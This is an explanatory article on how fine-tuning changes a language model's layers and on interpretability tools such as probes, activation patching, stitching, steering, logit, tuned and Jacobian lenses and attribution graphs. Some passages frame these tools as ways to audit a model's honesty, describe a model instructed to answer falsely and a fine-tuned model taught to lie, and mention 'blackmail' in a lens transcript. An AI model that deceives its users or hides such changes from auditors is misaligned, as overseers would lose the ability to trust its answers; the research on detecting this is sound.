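# How fine-tuned behaviour is spread across a language model's layers, from concept to answer

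## How a language model builds an answer layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word that could come next. Developers build one in two stages. Pretraining on a very large amount of text produces the base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers; later stages reward answers that people or other models rate highly. To do such training with fewer computing resources, researchers often use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in all, a LoRA addition of rank 16 is the product of two thin matrices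 with about 131,000 numbers in total.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks whose layers (typically several dozen) run in a fixed order. In a common view, the earlier and middle layers work out, for example, that a statement is false or a request is harmful, and the later layers turn the result into words. If this view is right, fine-tuning could change either stage, and someone who audits a model for honesty by inspecting only one stage might miss a change in the other.

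### One prompt, from tokens to answer

The correct continuation of the prompt "Is this statement true? The city of Bokaro is not in China. Answer:" is "True", because Bokaro is in India. The statement comes from a public collection of true and false sentences that *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used to compare base and post-trained models. Several of the base models did badly on negated sentences like this one.

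The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position, and at each position the model starts from a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next as a residual stream: a running total at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Writing h(ℓ) for the total after layer ℓ, the update at one position is

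h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, mixes their vectors in those proportions, transforms the mix and adds the result to the current position's stream. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, adding further vectors in response to patterns in the vector there. What a layer adds remains in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

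After the last layer, the model takes only the vector at the last position (here the colon after "Answer"), rescales it and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities. For this prompt, the relevant measure is the logit difference, the score of "True" minus the score of "False". If it is positive, the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False".

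Because the residual stream is a sum of the blocks' outputs, the logits are a sum of the blocks' contributions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiplying a block's output by the unembedding matrix shows how much that block contributed directly to the logit for "True". This calculation leaves out the block's indirect effect, which comes from changing the input of later blocks. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) uses this indirect effect to define coordination between layers. Two layers coordinate if the later one would compute something different had the earlier one written something different. Without coordination, a stack of any number of layers would amount to a series of independent edits.

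Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the Bokaro prompt, "Bokaro" comes before "not" and "China", so its position cannot represent whether the statement is true. The position of "China" is the first that can. From there, the information has to reach the colon. The colon can attend to the statement directly, at any layer, or it can get the information in a later layer from a position in between, such as "Answer", that has already attended to the statement. These are the only routes, because the residual stream is the only channel between components across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Locating the information therefore requires both a layer and a position.

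Word order also matters. The question comes first in this prompt, so the model can use it when processing the statement. If the question came at the end, the activations at the statement's tokens could not depend on it.

### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, for a property such as truth, the residual stream at some layer and some positions holds a pattern that varies with the property, whether or not the model's answer reveals that property. This pattern is called the concept representation. Later layers and positions would then compute the answer from it, a step called the readout.

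"Later" refers to both layer and token position. At the "Answer:" positions, even a low layer already takes in information from the statement's positions, so a change to the readout can be in quite early layers.

### Probes, patching, stitching and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal vectors without changing the model. For example, the researcher might collect the vectors for several hundred statements labelled true or false, train the probe on some of them, and test on the rest whether a weighted sum of each vector's numbers separates the two classes. Lenses, which translate an intermediate vector into vocabulary words, don't need labels.

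Accuracy is a poor scale for comparing a probe with the model's own answers, because a model that answers "False" to everything scores 50% on a balanced set even if its preference for "False" is reliably weaker on the true statements. Laubrock instead used d′, a measure of sensitivity from psychology. It depends on A, the share of random pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one gets the higher "True" score. The formula is d′ = √2 · z(A), where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If A is 0.5, d′ is 0, which is chance; 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1; and 0.24 gives about −1, which means the false statement usually gets the higher "True" score. A general bias toward one answer shifts all scores equally and doesn't change d′, so bias alone cannot make it negative.

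Activation patching does intervene. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt, saves its internal states, runs it on another prompt, and overwrites a chosen state in the second run with the saved one. Some invented numbers may help. On "Bokaro is not in China" the logit difference is +3. On "Bokaro is not in India", which is false, it is −1. Now copy the vector at the country's position, after some middle layer, from the China run into the India run, and suppose the logit difference rises to +2. The normalised effect is

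(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75,

so the patch carried three quarters of the difference. A value of 1 means that the patched run behaves like the source run and 0 that nothing happened. Values outside this range can occur, as *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes for its version of the formula.

One reason to measure logits rather than probabilities is that the same change in a logit can have very different effects on a probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The choice of measure can also change which parts of the network appear important. When Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched feed-forward outputs in GPT-2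 XL during factual recall, the last token of the subject appeared more important under the probability measure than under the logit difference. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately also lowers the wrong answer's logit, which can look like a repair.

Patching in only one direction can also miss part of a mechanism. Copying states from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary to keep it. If a behaviour needs both components A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, while breaking either one breaks the behaviour. If A and B are backups for each other, restoring either one is enough, and breaking only one has no visible effect.

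The saved states can also come from another model. A researcher can run the post-trained model on the Bokaro prompt and insert its states into the base model at chosen positions. The normalised effect then measures how much of the difference between the models those states carry. Model stitching is the extreme case. It replaces the states at every position at one layer, so the lower layers of one checkpoint (a saved version of the model) feed directly into the upper layers of the other. This works without an adapter only because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights.

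Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream and observing how the output changes. A typical choice is the average vector for true statements minus the average for false ones. Since adding almost any large vector will disturb a model, Laubrock compared the effects of such vectors with those of vectors along a hundred control directions.

### Decodable is not the same as used

If a probe perfectly separates true statements from false ones, the information is present in the layer's activations, but later layers may not use it. The probe may even have succeeded by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, which is to give each word a random label and see whether the probe learns those labels just as well.

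Information that can be decoded from a model's layers can still have little effect on its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that on trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with 74% accuracy, 37 times the chance rate. Only one matrix multiplication separates that layer from the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), category relations were decodable in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that encoded them often had little influence on the predicted words.

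*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that align with a truth probe also drive the model's answers. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits an internal vector into thousands of separate features, to rank features by how well they align with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False margin is to them. The tops of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while removing equally many features that only the probe favoured flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers built the rankings on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12% against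 8.5%, so the probe-only features do have some effect. The flips did not make the model more honest; in a batch of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing that information directly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) does this for questions about cause and effect. It takes a single number from the hidden state, swaps in the value from the reversed question, and checks whether the Yes/No answer flips. If the probe succeeds but the swap doesn't flip the answer, the model probably doesn't use the information, at least along the direction tested.

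### Rival accounts of what fine-tuning changes

Suppose the base model gets the Bokaro statement wrong, with a logit difference of −1, and the post-trained model gets it right, with a logit difference of +3. At least four accounts could explain the improvement. The table shows what each predicts when the stitching cut is between concept and readout.

| Account | Base model's probe, tested on the post-trained model | Post-trained states patched into the base model | Stitching: base below, post-trained above | Stitching: post-trained below, base above |
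|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive site | Fails, if at all, from that site onward | One layer and position carries nearly everything | Depends on which side of the cut the site lies | Depends on which side of the cut the site lies |
| Changed concept, unchanged readout | Loses accuracy at the statement's positions | The statement's states repair the answer | −1 | +3 |
| Unchanged concept, changed readout | Works at the statement's positions, worse at the last position | The statement's states do nothing; the states after it repair the answer | +3 | −1 |
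| Changes in both that depend on each other | May lose accuracy at both places | Early statement states alone repair little | −1 | −1 |

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, expressed the last account as a single number, the interaction. It is what the post-trained upper layers add when the post-trained lower layers feed them, minus what they add when the base model's lower layers feed them. If only the readout changed, the upper layers add 4 in both cases and the interaction is 0. If the concept and readout changes depend on each other, the upper layers add 4 with the post-trained lower layers and 0 with the base ones, so the interaction is 4. If only the concept changed, the upper layers add nothing in either case and the interaction is again 0. Telling a readout change from a concept change therefore also requires the amount added with the base lower layers.

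The single-site account is the easiest to confirm by mistake. As Heimersheim and Nanda stress, a patched state contains everything that earlier layers contributed to it, so a late enough patch at the last position will transfer the whole answer however many steps produced it. Supporting the account requires patches in both directions and evidence that the site computes the answer rather than merely passing it on. Redundancy can also hide a distributed mechanism, because when researchers disable one attention head, others sometimes make up for part of the loss, about 70% in one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite.

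Replacing the states at the statement's positions can mislead in the opposite way. By the middle layers, later positions may already hold the relevant information from the statement, in which case replacing the statement's states changes nothing, even if those states mattered in earlier layers. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the layers below it, which is why Laubrock repeated the exchange at twelve depths.

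Whether fine-tuning changes a model's concepts or only their readout can also depend on how long it runs. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but they still interpreted them correctly in prompts. Their internal vectors also still represented an omitted rule as equivalent to its surviving synonyms. These representations eroded too, but only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

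## Reading a model's intermediate layers with the logit, tuned and Jacobian lens

Unlike a linear probe, which detects only the property it was trained to detect, a lens can reveal a property that nobody was looking for, because it gives a ranked list of words from the model's whole vocabulary. But the unembedding, which produces such a list at the end of the network, normally receives only last-layer vectors. The three main lenses deal with this in different ways, which affects what each can show.

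### The logit lens

The simplest approach is to ignore the problem. The logit lens treats a middle-layer vector as if it were the last one:

scores = U · norm(h(ℓ)),

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. Since every layer adds to the residual stream, this amounts to deleting whatever the layers after ℓ would have added. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed the method in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

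*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Around layer 15 the lens gives "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. "Spider" is an intermediate step that is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and the lens shows it without any training.

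The logit lens works only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last layer, and in many models they don't. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. They also measured the lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing how often the lens and the final layer predict each word on average across a lot of text. At most layers the two distributions were 4 to 5 bits apart in KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times larger, are only 0.0068 bits apart. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, a word that rises in the lens's ranking from one layer to the next may do so whatever the prompt is about.

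### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to learn a correction for each layer:

scores = U · norm(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)).

A(ℓ) is a square matrix that can rotate and stretch the vector, and b(ℓ) is a constant that stands in for what the later layers add on average. The researchers ran the frozen model on ordinary text and trained A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's distribution over next words and the model's final distribution. A started as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million in total.

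The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, so training doesn't favour extracting facts that the model doesn't use. Its predictions were much less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output in every model family tested. Deleting the directions that most affected the lens's predictions also tended to change the model's own output disproportionately.

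### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates which words would become more likely, now or later in the text, if the vector at some layer changed slightly, whereas the tuned lens predicts the model's output from that vector.

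The tool for this is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of the middle vector. Every prompt and every pair of positions gives a different table, and the researchers averaged them:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t.

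The reading is then

scores = U · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)).

The average covers a thousand passages of 128 tokens from text like that used in pretraining. Averaging over passages removes whatever is peculiar to one context and leaves a general disposition to say a word. Including later positions lets a word score highly even if the model would only say it several tokens from now. (For Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, the researchers actually stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.)

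The method also gives each word w its own direction in the middle layer, v(w) = J(ℓ)ᵀ · u(w), where u(w) is the word's row in the unembedding with the linear part of the rescaling included. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order and averaged over contexts, a small step in this direction raises the word's score fastest. Researchers can therefore use the same vector to read a concept and to change it. For example, to swap "spider" for "ant", they exchange the activation's coordinates along those two directions and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

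Gurnee and colleagues call the listed concepts "verbalizable", meaning that the model could put them into words. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), Yan, Ding and colleagues said the lens lacked a detailed theory and developed one. In their analysis, the readings are an average over the outputs the model can be expected to produce, dominated by a few concepts and by the near future, so a listed word means something narrower than "what the model is thinking about".

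### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that the residual stream holds only two numbers, (b, c), and the vocabulary has only two words, "True" and "False". The score of "True" is the first number of the final vector and the score of "False" is the negative of that number, so the logit difference is twice the first number. In the middle layer, b is 0, and c is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The later layers rotate this vector by a quarter-turn, changing (b, c) into (c, −b). We can leave out the rescaling.

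For a true statement, the middle vector is (0, 1) and the final vector is (1, 0), so the logit difference is +2. For a false statement, the logit difference is −2.

The logit lens reads the first number of the middle vector, which is 0 in both cases, so it can't distinguish them even though the middle vector completely determines the answer. The tuned lens trains on many middle vectors paired with the model's outputs, learns to move c into first place, and gives +2 and −2. The Jacobian lens finds the same move by differentiation. A small change in c changes the first number of the final vector by the same amount, while b has no effect on it. The table of derivatives has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and multiplying it by the middle vector (0, 1) gives (1, 0), which again produces a reading of +2.

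With a small change to the example, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens give different readings. Let b now record whether the sentence is in an encyclopedic style, and suppose that in the lens's training text every true statement has this style and no false one does, so b always equals c. The untrained tuned lens reads b, and its predictions on this text are already perfect, so training has nothing to correct. If the model is then given a false statement in encyclopedic style, (1, −1), the tuned lens reads +2, but the model answers with −2. The Jacobian lens reads −2, because b has no effect on the answer and therefore gets no weight.

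Correlations in real text are never perfect, but the same problem arises. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, discusses it in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A regression from middle to final vectors also picks up the associations and conclusions that later layers usually add. A derivative describes the effect of a nudge too small to trigger that processing, so it stays closer to what the middle vector contains.

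### What appears at each depth

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply". The model counted to five and wrote nothing else. While it was producing the numbers, the Jacobian lens listed "thoughts" and "AI" near the top in the middle layers, along with "halfway" and "done", which track progress through the count. Neither "halfway" nor "done" was in the prompt or the answer. In the last few layers, the next word of the output replaced all of these words.

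The researchers, who number layers by percentage of depth, found the same three bands across a large body of text. The readings are mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they contain abstract words that persist across neighbouring positions, and after that they match the token the model is about to produce. Several statistics change at about the same two depths. For example, the lens's top words almost never match the model's next token in the early layers, match it slightly more often in the middle, and match it far more often in the last few layers.

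All these statistics come from the lens, so the noisy first third might be a fault of the lens and not a property of the model. The averaged derivative from those layers has to span the rest of the network, and a linear approximation over that many layers could easily be poor. The reviewers Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache asked for a test with inputs of graded strength, to see whether concepts switch on abruptly. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that also bears on the question about the lens, because it doesn't use one. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions, placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and measured where the resulting activation lay on the line between the two unblended cases. In early layers the activation moved smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38 it sat close to one country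 or the other and switched sharply between them.

So something in the model does change at that depth. The paper leaves open whether the early layers hold anything a person could put into words. When the input was an unblended country name, the lens detected it after only a few layers.

The bands may also be less distinct in other models. When Nanda and two colleagues repeated the layer comparison on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the middle region looked like two or three overlapping bands, with blurrier edges than in Sonnet 4.5.

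### Which lens finds the intermediate step

In the last few layers, all three lenses show the next token. They disagree most in the middle layers, where one would look for a concept that the model hasn't yet turned into an answer. On a question whose answer, "red", requires first identifying Mars, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" at similar depths, but only fragments such as "vah" before layer 58. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower in the ranking at some layers.

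Gurnee and colleagues call this skipping ahead, and it is a serious fault when the lens is used to find out what a layer represents. Suppose a model recognises a statement as true but will answer "False". Training a lens to match the final output favours showing "False" as early as possible. The problem was worse in the earliest layers, where they found that the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from the constant b(ℓ), which is the same for every input.

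They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step factual questions and word associations and larger on the other four sets, which included poetry and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last, and on poetry and associations it found almost none of the intermediate words. The order was reversed for predicting the next token. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final output, did best at this, and the Jacobian lens did worst.

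The researchers also tested whether the directions affect the model's output. On the multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. Swaps gave more mixed results. In one experiment the researchers swapped one concept for another, such as France for China, and checked whether the answers to questions about capitals, languages and so on changed to match. *J-Space* reports that they did in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 at double strength. At ordinary strength, the answers changed in 42 of 48 trials about countries and in none of the 48 about relations between numbers. Evidently, the lens can make a concept readable without giving good control over it.

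The tuned lens worked better in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026), which built a 12-layer model whose internal units have to behave like yes-or-no detectors. The paper traced how this model completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The logit lens showed the relevant machinery only in layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3. Over the middle layers in general, decoding accuracy rose from 0.05–0.08 with the logit lens to 0.30–0.36 with the tuned lens.

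The six layers probably overstate the gain, because Oskin read the logit lens at the final position but, for the tuned lens, chose the position with the most relevant output at each layer. The layer-3 evidence is also thin, since "worst" is the last of the five words listed, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration". Because "worst" is the answer, it could also be a case of skipping ahead. The layer-5 reading is more convincing because a feed-forward unit's output there decodes to "opposite", a step toward the answer that never appears in the model's output.

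### What a lens can miss

All three lenses express a vector as single tokens. "True" and "False" are single tokens in most vocabularies, but a reader has to piece together a concept like "the user prefers B" from fragments. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' transcripts, "blackmail" appears only as "black". For longer words, they also built a "template lens", which averages the activations from passages that lead up to a given word, subtracts the average for all the other words, and corrects for the ordinary spread of the activations. It identified "blackmail" correctly and worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance (theirs had about 12,700 words), and it sometimes skips ahead, as the tuned lens does.

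Even with a complete vocabulary, a lens would miss information that the model uses in some other form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear anywhere in the lens's readings. When they asked for the part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. In a related experiment, a past-tense sentence raised the output of a linear probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's list. The logit lens can miss a user's stated opinion in the same way. A concept's absence from the readings is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

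In Oskin's model, 78% of the feed-forward detectors responded cleanly to some property of the input, but the logit lens could turn the output of only 38.7% into a nameable category. Allowing the tuned lens as well raised this to 65.3%. Some of what the model computed without a nameable output was spread over many units, such as a signal for clause and sentence boundaries that involved 21 of them. These percentages are rough, and an ordinary transformer might give different ones.

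Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. They don't know whether the readings that make no sense to humans are noise or concepts without a name. The output is also an unordered list, so it can include "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them.

Nanda agrees with the central finding that models keep intermediate results in a readable shared format, but he expects the Jacobian lens to miss concepts and produce many false positives. In an audit, he would use it to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them. He also points out that a version restricted to the current token does only slightly better than the logit lens on the authors' own tests, so most of the measured gain comes from counting future tokens. The authors reply that the restricted version still gives visibly better readings in earlier layers. The tests might not register this, because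 a lens gets credit for finding the word at any layer, and the logit lens can often find it at a later one.

He also worried that replacing "France" might change the answer "Paris" only because the two words have similar directions, in which case the model might not be using France as a step. In response, the authors ran further experiments and found that, in the middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked considerably better than swapping the answer itself. Overlap between the two directions wouldn't explain that difference.

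On Qwen 3.6 27B, however, Nanda's group found that swapping the answer always worked better for multi-step facts. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could manage were too easy to need a separate step. The multilingual and spelling-error tests replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic tests did not, which he attributes to either his group's own errors or a weaker model. The evidence for the lens is thus strongest in Anthropic's own large models, and the company's researchers say they don't know how well the finding carries over to smaller ones. Checking this takes little compute. Fitting the lens with ten prompts works almost as well as with a thousand, and fitting a rough one with four prompts to a Qwen model of 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight GPUs.

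### Using a base model's lens on its fine-tuned version

Studying fine-tuning would be easier if the same lens worked before and after it. Belrose and colleagues tested this with Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA 13B. They trained one tuned lens on each model and applied both to Vicuna, using Vicuna's own unembedding each time. On general web text, the LLaMA lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the Vicuna lens. On assistant conversations, they found no significant difference.

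"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" concludes that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the tuned lens uses. That seems right for typical text, but the paper's score is an average over whole datasets, so a change confined to false statements or harmful requests would hardly affect it.

The choice between reusing the base model's lens and refitting it to the fine-tuned model also affects the reading. In the two-number example with b equal to 0, fine-tuning could teach the model to lie by reversing only the later layers, so that c reaches the first place with its sign flipped. The middle vector for a true statement is still (0, 1), but the base model's Jacobian lens reads it as "True" and the refitted lens reads it as "False". A researcher using only the refitted lens would wrongly think that the concept had changed, while one using only the base model's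 lens would miss the change in the later layers. Applying both lenses to the same vector reveals that change, because any disagreement must come from the later layers. The same caution applies to comparisons between base and post-trained models made with the Jacobian lens, including those of Gurnee and colleagues.

### Predicting where steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens's failure in the middle layers to predict where steering will work. For each layer, Billa computed the share of prompts on which the lens's top word was the correct answer. He then steered toward a chosen answer at that layer, using a difference of averages, and measured how much more probable the answer became. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the lens's accuracy was zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of task, including arithmetic and capital cities, and rose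 sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering toward these answers had little or no effect at the middle layer, a common default, but worked in the late layers.

The lens's accuracy also predicted which concepts could be steered. Billa built 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, matched in size and wording. Sets on which the lens had a higher best accuracy tended to have a larger best steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models (1 would mean an identical ordering). Without the matching, the correlation across kinds of task was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Accuracy and steering effect both rise with depth, but within tasks a correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for the layer.

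Billa's explanation is that the path from a late layer to the output is roughly linear, so adding a vector at that layer changes the scores by about what you get from applying the unembedding to the vector alone. A vector that points toward the target word therefore raises that word's score. This makes the result less surprising than the correlations make it seem, because the predictor and the outcome both depend on alignment with the unembedding matrix.

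The answers seemed to be present in the middle layers in some other form. At layer 15, a small nonlinear probe, trained to correct the vector before the unembedding, recovered more than 70% of them on every kind of task. A tuned lens made them visible only two to five layers earlier than the logit lens. But a nonlinear probe can compute part of the answer itself. On sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it recovered more than 50% of the answers at layer 1, where the model is unlikely to have worked out "Thursday" already. The probe may have learned which day follows which.

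The rule covers single-token answers and probably shouldn't be applied to broader behaviour. In a small Llama model, Billa found that the middle layer separated the two classes in his refusal test almost perfectly, and ordinary steering did work there.

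## Circuit evidence that concepts form before answers

A lens shows which words a layer's vector points toward, but not which earlier computation produced that vector or which later one uses it. To find out, researchers trace circuits, which are sets of internal components whose connections together produce a particular output. The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers a question about a state capital. Haiku is post-trained, but it presumably learned to recall capitals in pretraining.

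### How to build an attribution graph

Single neurons in the feed-forward blocks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replaced them with a much larger set of features, units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The auxiliary network that supplies these features is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

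ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ).

Here ŷ(ℓ) approximates the feed-forward output at layer ℓ, a(k) lists the feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) converts those activations into a contribution at layer ℓ. Training makes ŷ(ℓ) as accurate as possible while penalising active features, so that only a few are active at a time. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.

The approximation is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position attends to each earlier one) and the divisors in the model's rescaling steps at the values the original model computed. One feature's direct influence on another then becomes a simple product,

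influence of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t),

and the total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it. To take invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto a "Texas" feature contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes another 0.5, the total is 2.5, and the "Texas" feature becomes active if 2.5 is above its threshold.

An attribution graph is the network of all these influences for one prompt, from the input words to the output. Even a short prompt can give millions of connections, so an algorithm removes those that matter least to the output. The default setting keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then manually group features with similar meanings and roles.

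### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, identifying the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capitals in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score of "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group and partly directly. The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

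Since the graph describes the replacement model and not Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in Haiku. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals. So the model uses largely separate paths to determine which state is meant and what kind of answer to give.

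For the swap, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding "California" features. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the model must have machinery that takes a state as input and gives its capital. The swap doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes. Swaps to places that weren't US states needed stronger activation.

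The intervention method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so changes in features before that layer automatically match the direct effects the graph predicts. The changed answers are better evidence because the method doesn't guarantee them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently replicated this finding in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They traced the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons and no transcoder. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions,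 changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

Choosing 23 neurons by hand makes it easier to find the groups one already expects. The steering results are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that the two-step circuit isn't specific to one model or to transcoders.

A concept can also form several words before the model uses it. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the second line end in "habit", and the same kind of steering had no effect at other positions. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined,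 so Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack some of these features.

### Recalling a single fact

Before attribution graphs, work on factual recall from 2022 and 2023 led to a two-stage account of how models assemble information at one position and read it out at another. In this account, feed-forward layers first add facts about the subject to the representation at its last token. Attention at the last position of the prompt then extracts the fact needed to complete the prompt. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the position of "Jordan" would hold information about basketball, among other things, before attention at the last position extracts it.

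Ameisen and colleagues traced this prompt in an 18-layer research model, which gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. At the word "Jordan", they found a complicated set of mechanisms that add information about the player, as Nanda and colleagues had earlier. Some of this information reaches the output through attention, with no further feed-forward step, as extraction predicts.

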